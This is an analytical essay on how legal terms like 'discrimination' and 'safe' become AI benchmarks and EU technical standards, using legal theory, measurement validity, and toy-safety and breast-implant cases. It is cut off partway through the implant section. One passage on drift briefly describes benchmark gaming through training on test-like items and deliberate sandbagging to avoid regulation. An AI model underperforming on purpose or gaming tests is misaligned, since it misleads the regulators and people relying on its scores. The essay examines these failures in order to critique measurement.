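# Turning legal harm categories into tests of AI models, and what is lost

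## Legal harm categories, rules and standards, and what a test can measure

Laws that apply to artificial intelligence (AI) often name the harms they forbid in broad terms, such as "discrimination", "significant harm" or "systemic risk". Courts and regulators settle the limits of these legal harm categories by interpretation. Engineers test AI models by giving them prompts, counting the answers that fall into some class, and comparing the resulting rate with a threshold. Lawmakers increasingly rely on combining legal interpretation with such tests. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 studies for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points to several provisions of the EU AI Act that depend on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which developers use to compare models.

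A company selling hiring software might cite a model's 93 per cent accuracy on a bias benchmark as evidence that its customers will comply with the law against discriminating against job applicants because of their sex. Because that law specifies no test questions or percentages, and the score involves no employers or applicants, connecting the two requires decisions about what discrimination is, which part of it to look for, and how much of it to tolerate. Legal theorists have long studied some of these decisions as a choice between rules and standards, and social scientists have studied others as problems of measurement.

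### Rules and legal standards

A driver on a road with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour knows before setting out what the law requires. Montana once required only that daytime drivers keep to a "reasonable and prudent" speed. Parchomovsky and Stein (2015) explain in *Catalogs* that people cannot work out in advance exactly what this kind of law requires, because a court or an agency settles that only after the fact.

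Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from legal standards only by when they get their content. A rule has its content before people act, while a legal standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", gets most of its content afterwards, when someone applies it. Either can be simple or complex. A legislature could write a rule with hundreds of conditions, and a judge could apply a legal standard by looking at a single fact. Kaplow thinks much of the familiar complaint that rules catch too much or too little is really about simple rules.

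Timing matters because it costs something to find out what the law ought to require, and someone has to pay. The author of a rule pays in advance, for research and drafting. A legal standard is cheap to draft, but everyone who wants to obey it has to work out what it means for them, and courts do that work again in each dispute. The better choice therefore depends on how often the question comes up. Suppose that a rule costs 100 units to write and 1 unit each time someone applies it, while a legal standard costs 20 to write and 5 to apply. Over *n* cases the totals are:

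- rule: 100 + *n*
- legal standard: 20 + 5*n*

The rule and the standard cost the same, 120, when there are 20 cases. For five cases, the standard costs 45 and the rule 105. For a thousand, the standard costs 5,020 and the rule 1,100. This is a reasonable first explanation of why the law sets a numerical speed limit for highways but uses "reasonable care" to cover the many kinds of rare accidents.

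This calculation assumes that the rule and the standard produce equally good answers. If the rule's mistakes cost society *e* units more per case than the standard's, the break-even point moves to 80/(4 − *e*) cases. The rule then breaks even at 40 cases if *e* is 2, and never if *e* is 4 or more. An automated test of an AI model is like an extreme version of a rule, because it is expensive to build and cheap to run again on the next model, and whether it is worth building depends almost entirely on *e*.

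Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, shows why *e* is hard to keep down. Diver uses "rule" loosely, for any formula in which an agency states its policy, and wants three qualities from it. The words should have a meaning that everyone concerned accepts (transparency), people should be able to apply them without much effort (accessibility), and the results should be the ones the policymaker wanted (congruence). The running example is the retirement of airline pilots. A pilot should stop flying when the expected cost of the accidents he might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. Diver tries three ways of writing that down:

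- Nobody may fly after turning sixty. Everyone understands this, but it grounds many pilots who should continue and may keep a few in the air who should not.
- Nobody may fly who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". On its face this fits the aim, yet two officials could easily apply it in opposite ways to the same pilot.
- Nobody may fly whose age, blood pressure, eyesight, hours in the air and other values fall within certain combinations in a set of tables. This may sort pilots accurately, and it is a burden to use.

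Adding exceptions to the age limit does not help much. An exception for the "reasonably healthy" makes the rule vague again. An exception for those who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear, but those abilities have little to do with flying.

Making a formula more precise therefore changes the source of errors from officials misapplying it to drafters misspecifying it, because drafters cannot foresee every circumstance in which it will apply. Diver sketches an experiment to measure the three qualities, in which a sample of the people whom the formula addresses would be given hypothetical cases. The experiment would record how often they agree with the rulemaker, how often they agree with each other, and how long they take. He adds that such figures would be "only expensive proxies" for the values behind them.

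Legislators sometimes leave a term open on purpose. The more members a legislature has, and the further apart their values are, the harder it is to agree on an exact line, so Diver expects legislatures to prefer wording like "unreasonable risk", especially where fewer people will later help decide what the wording means. Legislators may also leave a term open because an error would be grave. Diver cites the US Supreme Court's concern about rigid death penalty statutes, where a misclassification means a wrongful execution. And when cases are rare or very unlike each other, by Kaplow's analysis it is better to wait until a case arises to settle what the term requires. An open term may therefore reflect a considered choice that somebody should look at each case, or a disagreement that the legislature left to others, and readers often can't tell which from the statute alone.

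Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalisation. The rule-maker picks a feature that tends to go along with what matters and ignores the rest, so the rule can cover too much or too little. For example, a restaurant might put up a "No dogs allowed" sign because dogs tend to annoy diners. The rule is over-inclusive because it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it does not keep out a bear or a pig. A minimum driving age of sixteen has the same two faults as a guide to who drives responsibly, and legislators know this when they vote for it.

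Schauer holds that a rule exists only where people follow a generalisation even when doing so doesn't serve its purpose, which he calls entrenchment. A waiter who turns away a quiet guide dog because of a "no dogs" sign is following a rule, while one who lets it in because it will bother nobody is treating the sign as a rule of thumb. The same wording can therefore be either, depending on how people treat it.

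Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) defends rules against the objection that they produce wrong answers by design, pointing out that decision-makers err too. Tight rules reduce officials' mistakes but increase those caused by the rules themselves, and loosening the rules does the opposite. Rules also redistribute power. A police officer who enforces a speed limit of 55 decides only how fast a car was going, while an officer told only to "ensure safe driving" also decides what speed is dangerous.

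### From a concept to a score

Social class, the quality of a teacher and the fairness of a decision cannot be measured directly, as height more or less can be with a ruler. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought into computer science the method that social scientists use to measure such things. The researcher starts with a concept, such as socioeconomic status, and writes a working definition that specifies which understanding of the concept is meant. The researcher then chooses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the concept. For socioeconomic status, the proxy is usually income. A procedure turns the proxy into a score for each person, and if the score will be used to decide anything, somebody adds a threshold.

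Every step rests on an assumption that may be false. Income understates the status of a wealthy artist who earns little. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer who makes hiring and promotion decisions using past salary as a proxy for "employee quality", calculated as average pay over three years. Existing pay gaps between men and women, and between racial groups, then reappear as differences in quality. The procedure can also be flawed when the definition is sound. The UK's Universal Credit benefit system measured a claimant's income over a rolling month, so wages of £1,000 each, paid on 30 March and 29 April, could fall into the same window and make a person on £1,000 a month look like one on £2,000.

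Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. The scores should look plausible, and the test should cover the whole concept and nothing else. The scores should agree with those from other measures already shown to be sound, and should not vary with things that ought to be unrelated. They should also predict what the concept should predict and support what researchers already believe about it. The seventh aspect is the consequences of using the scores. Validity is a matter of degree, so no test simply passes or fails. Reliability is a related but separate requirement that the same input give much the same result each time. A model of teacher effectiveness gave one New York teacher with over 26 years' experience 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

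The most important examples for law are those in which the proxy was convenient and looked harmless. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Arrests include innocent people and leave out every crime that the police did not solve. Some American health programmes chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs, on the assumption that patients with higher costs had greater needs. Black patients with the same needs had lower costs because they had less access to care, and in one such model only 18 per cent of the patients selected were Black. Comparing one test with another would not necessarily have exposed the fault, since COMPAS would probably agree quite well with other tools that count arrests.

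Disagreement about the concept itself creates a further difficulty. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the long dispute over mathematical definitions of fairness is mostly about values, and that conducting it in formulas excludes the people with the most at stake. Choosing a formula for "discrimination" in a statute may likewise look like a technical decision when it answers the question that the legislature left open.

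Researchers have recently begun to check AI benchmarks in this way. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, and called for better practice and a checklist for new benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the other. This was often not the case for benchmarks of bias, refusal and unsafe content detection, and many of the correlations were near zero or negative.

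That alone does not prove that the benchmarks are bad, because bias may be several things, as Desai and colleagues note. Their result for BBQ, a widely used set of questions about social stereotypes, is harder to dismiss. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the passage gives too little information to tell. A model with a stereotype about men may answer "John", but so may a model that just reasons badly. The models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with their rankings on other bias benchmarks. The difference in average correlation was 0.15, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.07 to 0.23.

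The study did not control for general ability, which raises a model's results on many tests at once, so it would be too strong to say that BBQ measures only reasoning. But a higher score could still come from a more capable model that is no fairer, so the hiring company can take little reassurance from its 93 per cent. Its situation is common. Desai and colleagues found that developers of recent commercial models often report accuracy on BBQ as their only bias result, although BBQ has a separate bias score.

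Some other benchmarks do well when their validity is checked. OR-Bench tests whether a model refuses harmless requests, and its rankings matched those of other benchmarks of the same behavior far more closely than they matched any measure of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

### The chain from legal term to test

Six decisions lie between the prohibition and the 93 per cent. The table follows them for the hiring example.

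| Link | What someone decides | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret | Whether "discrimination" means different treatment, unequal results or both | Courts and regulators; before they rule, company lawyers |
| Narrow | To look only at sex, and only at English text | Regulators, standards bodies or the developer |
| Choose a proxy | To count stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions | The researchers who design the benchmark |
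| Build items | Which questions to ask, and which answers are right | The same researchers, and the annotators they hire |
| Score | To match answers against a key, or have another model grade them | The researchers, or the developer who runs the test |
| Set a threshold | Whether 93 per cent is enough | A regulator, a standards committee, the developer or nobody |

The later steps from statute to test are often taken by people with less legal authority. A judge who interprets "discrimination" gives public reasons, and the losing side can usually appeal. The team that picks the proxy may be a handful of academics who had no statute in mind and never expected a regulator to read their paper. In EU product law, standards bodies take several of the steps at once, through the harmonised standards they write at the Commission's request. Diver's remark about legislatures is relevant here. When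 a parliament cannot agree on where to draw a line, it leaves the term open, and a much smaller group then draws the line, perhaps without noticing that it was in dispute.

Lawyers pay little attention to the middle links, where much goes wrong. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people whose job is to test systems built on language models for demeaning or stereotyped treatment of social groups. One had found that many samples in a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate speech detection merely contained gendered keywords. Another said that every public benchmark their team used had a few rows that made no sense. A third needed tests for the workplace and could find only tests for casual chat. Twelve interviews, mostly with staff of technology companies, cannot show how common these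 faults are, as Harvey and colleagues acknowledge. But all 12 people had at some point dropped a public test because it did not suit their purpose.

The form of a test can matter more than its subject. Desai and colleagues found that scores for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark agreed more closely than scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks. The method of grading can matter too. Many newer benchmarks ask for free text and have a second language model mark it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) uses the same measurement theory to examine whether this practice is sound. In the data of Desai and colleagues, whether two benchmarks both used a model as the marker helped predict how similar their rankings would be. Once they took that into account, whether the benchmarks had the same subject did not improve the prediction at all.

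Most benchmarks have no threshold for when a score becomes a problem. One person interviewed by Harvey and colleagues described running a test, getting a number, and having to ask "when will this number become problematic?" American hiring law is unusual in having a threshold, the four-fifths rule, which was set by federal agencies rather than test designers. Where no agency has set one, the developer chooses the threshold and can do so after seeing the score.

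### When a test becomes a rule

A court applying a legal standard decides what the law required after looking at what happened, whereas a test with a pass mark has its content fixed before anyone uses the model. By Kaplow's definition, letting such a test settle the legal question turns the standard into a rule, with a rule's errors. Such tests will fail some models that would have harmed nobody. For example, a bias test that counts negative words near the names of ethnic groups will mark down an accurate history of persecution. Such tests will also pass some harmful models, such as one that answers multiple-choice questions flawlessly but writes weaker references for women than for men.

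How serious this is depends on how entrenched the test is, in Schauer's sense. A regulator who reads a score alongside complaints, logs and expert opinion is using a rule of thumb, and can set the score aside when the other evidence points elsewhere. If a passing score ends the inquiry, the test is a rule. Much law lies in between, with a pass creating a presumption that other evidence can overturn. In practice, overturning it depends on someone having the means and the motive to bring that evidence.

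Schauer observes that letting the guide dog into the restaurant seems a modest thing for an official to do, whereas extending the sign to cover bears looks like making new law. He warns that this contrast depends on one's view of official power. With AI tests, a developer whose harmless model fails has good reason to ask for an exception, which is the modest kind of request. A person harmed by a model that passed has to persuade an authority to go beyond its own test. Authorities will therefore probably correct over-inclusion sooner than under-inclusion.

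Switching from a vague formula to an exact one is supposed to replace errors of application with errors of specification. In Diver's pilot example, this happens almost completely, because officials seldom get a birthday wrong. A regulator who adopts a benchmark takes on errors of specification but also keeps some errors of application, because some items are mislabeled, grading models make mistakes, and scores shift with the wording of a prompt.

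Exact criteria can still be better than open wording, because they treat like cases alike, let developers know where they stand, and restrain officials who might favour one company over another. Diver expects the pull towards exact criteria to be strongest where an agency faces a great many cases. He also notes that licensing criteria tend to be vaguer than prohibitions, since a licence depends on predicting future conduct in complicated surroundings, and simple criteria predict this badly. Testing a model before release involves both this kind of prediction and a very large number of cases. The number of cases favours exact criteria, while the difficulty of prediction favours vaguer ones, and no general argument settles which consideration should win.

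### Model, system and effect on people

Testing a model's behaviour is also different from testing the system around it or its effect on people. Model behaviour is what an AI model outputs or does under stated conditions. A system is the model together with its data, instructions, filters, interface and the people who operate it. The effect on people is what happens to somebody's job, money, safety or standing as a result. In the hiring example, the model may rate two equal candidates equally, while the system shows the recruiter only the first ten names, in an order that depends on gaps in employment. A woman who took three years off to raise a child is then never invited to interview, although the prohibition is there to protect her.

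Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in a different paper also called *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures from 257 articles on the ethics of AI and sorted them by the part of the system each one examines. Some measures fell into more than one category. Of the total, 57 per cent examined the model, 43 per cent its output, about a quarter the interaction between users and outputs, and 16 per cent data. Among measures of fairness, the concept closest to discrimination law, 87.5 per cent concerned the model or its output. The main search ended in August 2023, so the figures miss most of the recent work on language models. There is little sign that the balance has changed; to keep their study manageable, Desai and colleagues left out every benchmark that needed a human marker or more than one exchange with the model.

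Rismani and colleagues connect the levels with a method from safety engineering. A component has an attribute, such as how a model distributes its positive decisions between groups. A measure quantifies the attribute, and a criterion sets the acceptable range. Outside that range there is a hazard, a condition in which harm can occur. Harm to a person may follow later, or not at all. Harm can also occur when every part works as intended, because of how the parts combine. For that reason, engineers who study accidents regard safety as a property of the whole system, but few of the 791 measures assess the whole system.

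Model-level tests are still useful. They are often the only tests anyone can run before release, and if a model produces stereotyped text on request, there is good reason to worry about the products built on it. But inferring harm from the results also requires evidence about who uses the system and what they do with its answers.

### Five kinds of loss

Part of the legal harm category can be lost at each link, and not always in the same way. The most obvious loss is *omission*, where no test covers part of the legal harm. For example, a statute might ban discrimination on grounds of disability as well as sex, while the benchmark has no items about disability. Omission usually happens when someone narrows the concept, and it is comparatively easy to find by checking the list of test items against the statute.

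*Substitution* is harder to spot. The test measures something related to the legal harm but different from it, usually because that is easier to measure. The American health programmes used costs in place of medical needs, and BBQ accuracy may partly measure reasoning rather than fairness. Because the score is still named after the legal harm, a reader of the report has no sign that anything is missing.

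A *loss of context* occurs when legality depends on facts outside the model's output, such as consent or purpose, and the test doesn't include those facts. For example, a model that supplies a woman's home address breaks no law if she asked it to pass the address to a courier, but the same text may help a man commit a crime if he requested it and a court has ordered him to stay away from her. Better scoring can't distinguish the two cases because the output is identical.

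A *loss of judgement* happens when a threshold or score replaces the justification, balancing or proportionality that the law requires. The age limit for pilots is a pure case, because its purpose requires someone to weigh the risk a pilot poses against the cost of replacing him, and nobody does so once the limit is in force. The loss can occur even with an excellent proxy. If a law permits unequal treatment for a good enough reason, a perfectly accurate measure of unequal treatment would still leave out the hearing at which an employer gives the reason and somebody decides whether it is good enough.

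The remaining kind, *drift*, develops over time, either because the law changes and the test does not, or because developers optimise for the test until it stops tracking the harm. In the first case, a court might extend "sex discrimination" to a new group while the benchmark keeps its old questions. The second is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law (after Charles Goodhart), the principle that a measure degrades once people treat it as a target.

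Suppose a model's score is *T* + *G*, where *T* is the quality that matters legally and *G* is anything else that raises the score. While nobody is trying to do well on the test, *G* varies little and the score ranks models roughly by *T*. Once a model needs a score of 90 to be sold, developers will raise whichever part is easier to raise. For example, two models might both start at 70, with a *T* of 60 and a *G* of 10. One company spends a year on the underlying problem, raises *T* to 75 and fails with 85. Its rival trains on questions that resemble the test, raises *G* to 32 and passes with 92. The worse model now scores higher, even though the test questions haven't changed.

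This can happen without anyone cheating, because public test items end up in training data. Developers seldom disclose that data, so outsiders cannot easily tell a fair model from one trained on the test questions. Half of the practitioners in the study by Harvey and colleagues were uncomfortable with using public benchmarks for this reason. Eriksson and colleagues describe two other ways scores can mislead. Developers can deliberately train a model to underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and they have an incentive to do so wherever a high score brings heavier regulation. Scores on many safety benchmarks also rise with general capability, so a company can present ordinary technical progress as progress in safety. Keeping test items secret keeps them out of training data, but it also prevents the people whom the law protects, and their lawyers, from checking the questions.

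## Toys and breast implants: how EU law turned "safe" into technical standards

European lawmakers have relied on laboratory tests to decide what is "safe" since the 1970s, and the EU's AI Act applies the same method to high-risk AI systems. Politicians set a broad goal, and committees of engineers then specify what a laboratory should measure. Even for toys, which should be an easy case because nobody disputes that choking is a harm, the committees have had to settle questions that look more like policy than engineering, such as how much paint to assume a child swallows in a day.

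### From detailed directives to the New Approach

In the 1960s and 1970s, two European countries might have different rules for the same product, and a manufacturer selling in both had to satisfy both sets, even if they protected people equally well. The European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, tried to open up trade by replacing the national rules with a single directive, a law that obliges every member state to achieve the same result, and filling it with technical specifications. Every government had to agree to the text, and they had to negotiate again when technology changed. In March 1985 Paul Channon, a British trade minister, told the House of Commons that technical harmonisation had been "disappointingly slow" (Hansard, 1985).

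The Low Voltage Directive of 1973 already provided an alternative for electrical goods. It listed a few safety objectives and left the details to standards bodies. If equipment met their standards, the authorities treated it as safe.

Then, in 1979, a court judgment reduced the number of common rules the Community needed. German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25 per cent alcohol, which kept Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur, out of German shops. The Court of Justice, the Community's highest court, held that a member state must normally admit a product lawfully sold in another, unless it has a pressing reason such as public health or consumer protection. The Community therefore did not need to agree on a minimum strength for liqueurs, and could concentrate on products that governments might still lawfully block, mostly on grounds of health and safety.

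In May 1985 the governments turned the electrical model into a general one, called the "New Approach". The Council of the European Union's *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985) limits legislation to "essential safety requirements" and leaves the specifications to standards bodies. The specifications are voluntary, but national authorities must presume that a product that follows them meets the essential requirements. A manufacturer that doesn't follow them must prove by other means that its product is safe. Channon told the Commons that the new arrangements would "simplify and speed up" how standards were set, according to Hansard (1985).

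In Kaplow's terms, this system attaches an optional rule to a legal standard. Manufacturers who want certainty can follow the rule, and those with an unusual product can argue that it meets the legal standard. The Council also wanted the essential requirements to be precise enough for a certification body to apply them when no technical standard existed.

The Community passed a New Approach directive on toys in 1988 and one on medical devices in 1993. The EU's New Legislative Framework overhauled the system in 2008, tightening the supervision of testing bodies and giving later product laws a common template. Regulation 1025/2012 then set out how the Commission requests standards and how governments can object to them.

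### How a technical standard gains legal force

For toys, the process has six steps, and a seventh if somebody finds a fault:

1. **Essential requirement.** The European Parliament and the Council pass a law with a broad goal. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), toys must not "present a risk to the safety or health of users" in intended or foreseeable use, bearing in mind how children behave. This regulation will replace the current directive, from 2009, on 1 August 2030, according to Bureau Veritas' *EU Toy Safety Regulation 2025/2509 Published* (2025).
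2. **Request.** The Commission asks a European standards body to write a technical standard that covers the requirement. For toys this is CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, a private association.
3. **Drafting.** CEN's technical committee on toys writes the text. Its experts come from the national standards bodies, which anyone may join for a fee. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, note that the expert's institution pays it.
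4. **Assessment.** The Commission checks the result against its request.
5. **Citation.** If satisfied, the Commission publishes the standard's number and title, though not its text, in the EU's Official Journal.
6. **Presumption of conformity.** From then on, authorities throughout the EU must presume that a toy which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.
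7. **Formal objection.** A member state or the European Parliament can argue that the standard falls short. The Commission consults a committee of national officials, and may then withdraw the citation or restrict it.

The presumption also determines who has to assess the toy before it goes on sale. A manufacturer who follows cited standards for every hazard can do the assessment alone, put the CE marking on the toy and sell it anywhere in the EU. If no such standard exists, or the manufacturer follows it only in part, a notified body has to examine the toy first. Notified bodies are independent testing organisations, mostly private companies, authorised by a member state. Using one takes time and money, so Gornet and Maxwell consider harmonised standards close to compulsory in practice.

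Since 1985, a safeguard clause has limited this presumption by requiring a member state to take a dangerous product off the market even if its paperwork is in order. The government must then tell the Commission whether a flaw in the standard itself was the cause. The test is therefore only partly entrenched, in Schauer's sense. But an authority usually needs a reason to investigate, and in the cases below that reason was often an accident.

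### The small-parts cylinder

EU law applies the duty not to endanger children to choking by testing whether an object fits into a small cylinder. The 2009 directive narrows the duty to a requirement that toys clearly intended for children under three, and any parts that can come off them, be too large for a child to swallow or inhale. EN 71-1, the harmonised standard on the mechanical and physical properties of toys, specifies the cylinder. It is 31.7 mm wide inside, with a base sloping at 45 degrees, so it is 25.4 mm deep on one side and 57.1 mm deep on the other. The Government of Canada's *Toys Regulations* (2011) and American law specify the same cylinder.

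A tester twists and pulls the toy to see what comes off, then places the toy and each loose part in the cylinder in every orientation, without squeezing them. STC's *Identify Potential Choking Hazards*, a guide from a testing company, explains that anything that fits entirely inside fails, so a ball 31 mm across fails and one 33 mm across passes. The check takes seconds, and two laboratories will nearly always agree on the result, which is not true of many AI benchmarks.

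Even "fits" needs a definition, and countries define it differently. In the American test, according to a comparison by STC, the part settles under its own weight, and paper, fabric, yarn, elastic and string are exempt. Elsewhere, the tester may push the part with a force of up to one pound.

The cylinder catches the parts that most people would worry about, such as buttons, beads, dolls' eyes and the wheels of toy cars. It misses some larger objects that can also choke a child. Neofotistos, Cowles and Sharma (2017), in *Choking Hazards*, examined 303 children's products that American manufacturers recalled as choking hazards between 2003 and 2014. In 17.1 per cent of them, or about 52 products, the dangerous object was too large for the cylinder. Such objects were involved in three of the four deaths linked to the recalled products. In two of those three, small children choked on plastic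 nails from a toy tool bench. The nails were three inches (76 mm) long and passed the test because they stuck out of the cylinder by about 19 mm.

The study comes from Kids In Danger, which campaigns for safer children's products, and four deaths are too few to support a percentage. Recalls also cover only products that got past the test and caused trouble, so they don't show how many deaths the cylinder has prevented. Kids In Danger adds that children have grown taller since experts chose the cylinder's size, but it assumes that throats have grown to match and gives no measurements. Still, three deaths are enough to prove that an object can pass the test and still kill. The other 83 per cent of the recalls point to a different weakness. Those objects were small enough to fail the cylinder test, and the manufacturers had tested the products before sale, so presumably many of the parts stayed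 attached in the laboratory and broke off at home.

Neofotistos and colleagues want a larger cylinder. It would catch the toy nails but also ban many harmless toys, the same trade-off between errors that Diver described for pilots. Changing the shape of the test might work better. Gregori, Papappicco and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of 2D and 3D Imaging Descriptors with Large Language Models*, point out that an object's sharpness, curvature and proportions affect where it lodges in the airway and how badly it injures the child, and that a size limit ignores all of these. Their evidence is a single metal object taken from one child's throat. For under-threes' toys, the point matters less than it seems, because a small sharp object already fails the cylinder test. It matters more for long thin objects that pass because they stick out of the top.

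The age limit led to a worse failure. Small parts are allowed in toys for children over three, because older children put fewer things in their mouths. But they lick the suction cup on a toy dart to make it stick. EN 71-1 therefore required the cup to stay on the dart when a tester pulled it with a force of 60 newtons. In toys for under-threes, parts of more than 6 mm had to withstand 90 newtons, so the dart test used less force even though older children are stronger.

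In 1997 a nine-year-old in Sweden sucked the cup off a toy dart, inhaled it and suffocated. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 April 2007* (2007) also lists two deaths in Britain, eight in the United States and the death of a four-year-old that Spain reported in August 2005. Spain formally objected to the standard, and the Commission agreed that it did not cover the risk. Ten years after the Swedish death, the Commission attached a warning to the standard's citation, after which makers of these toys needed a notified body's approval.

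In January 2024 Germany objected that EN 71-1 did not protect children's fingers on wave rollers, low ride-on toys that a child steers and drives with the feet while the hands hang free near the wheels. The standard's requirements covered particular kinds of toy and mechanism, and its definition of a "driving mechanism" did not include the wave roller's. CEN's committee replied that the toy in the reported accident seemed to fail the existing finger test anyway, and that the committee was already drafting new requirements. Germany answered that the new draft showed the existing standard was inadequate. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1785* (2025) upheld the objection 20 months after Germany made it, and removed the presumption of conformity for wave rollers only.

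This is a clear case of omission, because a committee writing detailed requirements cannot list toys that nobody has invented yet. In the new regulation, the European Parliament and Council acknowledge that some toys met every particular requirement and were still dangerous. They therefore keep the general duty alongside the detailed requirements and let authorities act against any toy that presents a risk.

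### Heavy metals and the choice of what to measure

Choking happens at once, but lead and arsenic harm a child slowly, and the harm depends on how much the child takes in. A rule can limit either the bioavailability of these substances or their migration. *European Commission v Federal Republic of Germany* (2013), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, defines bioavailability as the amount of a substance that the body absorbs and is then available for biological processes. Migration is the amount that passes out of the toy, for example into stomach juices. Bioavailability is closer to the harm, but migration is what a laboratory can measure, by soaking a sample in dilute acid.

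The 1988 toy directive limited the daily bioavailability of lead from toys to 0.7 micrograms (µg) and of arsenic to 0.1 µg. Because laboratories could not check these limits directly, CEN converted them into migration limits in another harmonised standard, EN 71-3. The conversion assumed that a child swallows 8 milligrams of toy material a day. For lead, 0.7 µg in 8 mg is 87.5 mg per kilogram, and CEN set the limit at 90 mg per kilogram.

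For arsenic the same sum gives 12.5, but CEN set the limit at 25. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 March 2012* (2012) explains that the drafters raised the limits for arsenic and antimony to make the tests feasible for laboratories, and lowered the limit for barium to reduce children's exposure. A child who swallowed 8 mg of material at the arsenic limit would take in 0.2 µg, twice the amount that the directive allowed the body to absorb. If the child absorbed only half of it, the amount would still be within the directive's limit. But the drafters did not double the arsenic limit for that reason, and national authorities had to presume that the toy complied.

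In 2009 the legislature replaced this arrangement and put migration limits into the directive itself. Each limit comes from a formula:

limit = (share allotted to toys × tolerable daily intake × body weight) ÷ material swallowed per day

For arsenic, scientists took 1 µg per kilogram of body weight as the tolerable daily intake. Toys may contribute up to 5 per cent of that, so a 7.5 kg child may take in 0.375 µg a day from toys. The Dutch public health institute estimated that a child swallows 8 mg a day of material scraped off a toy, such as paint, 100 mg of dry or brittle material, such as chalk, and 400 mg of liquid or sticky material, such as finger paint. Dividing 0.375 µg by each amount gives arsenic limits of 47, 3.8 and 0.9 mg per kilogram of material.

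Several of these numbers are choices. The EU's scientific advisers recommended that toys contribute no more than 10 per cent of the tolerable intake. The legislature halved that share for the most toxic metals, which also halved their limits.

The table compares the old limits with the new. The third column is the old daily limit divided by 8 mg. Every column after the second is in mg/kg.

| Metal | 1988 limit (µg absorbed per day) | 1988 limit in 8 mg | EN 71-3 | 2009, scraped-off | 2009, dry | 2009, liquid |
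|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antimony | 0.2 | 25 | 60 | 560 | 45 | 11.3 |
| Arsenic | 0.1 | 12.5 | 25 | 47 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| Barium | 25 | 3,125 | 1,000 | 56,000 | 4,500 | 1,125 |
| Lead | 0.7 | 87.5 | 90 | 160 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Mercury | 0.5 | 62.5 | 60 | 94 | 7.5 | 1.9 |

Germany had voted against the new directive, and in January 2011 it asked the Commission for permission to keep the old limits. Its main evidence was that the directive had raised every limit for scraped-off material. It also argued that exposures from all three kinds of material should be added together, because a child might handle all three on the same day. The Commission refused for antimony, arsenic and mercury, but let Germany keep its limits for lead and barium until July 2013 at the latest.

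In case T-198/12 the General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the refusal in May 2014. According to Courthouse News, the court used EN 71-3 to convert the German limits into migration limits and found them looser than the new ones for dry and liquid material, and stricter only for scraped-off material, which is harder for a child to get at. Germany appealed and lost. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-360/14 P Germany v Commission* (2015) accepts that a member state may judge a risk differently from the EU legislature, even without new scientific evidence. But the state has to show that its own limits protect people better, which Germany had not done.

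Whether the German or the new EU limits for arsenic were stricter depends on whether one compares the laws or the tests. German law allowed a child to absorb 0.1 µg of arsenic a day, while the new directive allows 0.375 µg to migrate from each kind of material. By these figures, Germany's limit was stricter for all three kinds of material, unless a child absorbs less than about 27 per cent of the arsenic that comes out of the toy. In the tests, the German limit was much looser for two of the three. A child who swallowed 400 mg of finger paint at the old limit of 25 mg/kg would take in 10 µg of arsenic, a hundred times the figure in the German law.

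The General Court was probably right to compare the tests, because the tests determined which toys reached the shops. The result is still odd, because the German government was defending a limit that the test had never enforced for finger paint, and it lost partly because of an assumption about 8 mg that a standards committee had made years earlier.

Germany did win on lead. The European Food Safety Authority had found in 2010 that no safe dose of lead exists, and the European Commission admitted that the new limits no longer protected children well enough. This was a fairly quick case of drift, since the limits had not yet come into force. The General Court annulled the lead part of the decision as contradictory, because the Commission had found Germany's case justified but then set a deadline that amounted to a refusal. The EU cut the lead limits in 2017, to 23 mg/kg for scraped-off material.

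The same dispute contains an example of substitution. The 2009 directive limits nitrosamines, a group of chemicals that includes carcinogens, in toys for under-threes and toys meant for the mouth. The limits came from a study that assumed a child has contact with balloons for five hours a year. Germany pointed out that experts assume children under three mouth things for three hours a day, or about 1,100 hours a year. The European Commission conceded that the legislature had used the balloon figures because it lacked realistic data for rubber toys, and it let Germany keep limits five to ten times stricter.

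### The PIP breast implants

Testing a product this way relies on the product tested being the same as the one sold. For about a decade, this was not true of breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). The 1993 medical devices directive required a notified body to be involved before devices of this risk class could be sold, so PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. According to Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017), TÜV's task was to audit PIP's quality system, meaning the procedures and records a manufacturer uses to control its production. TÜV also examined the design file, which named an approved medical silicone.

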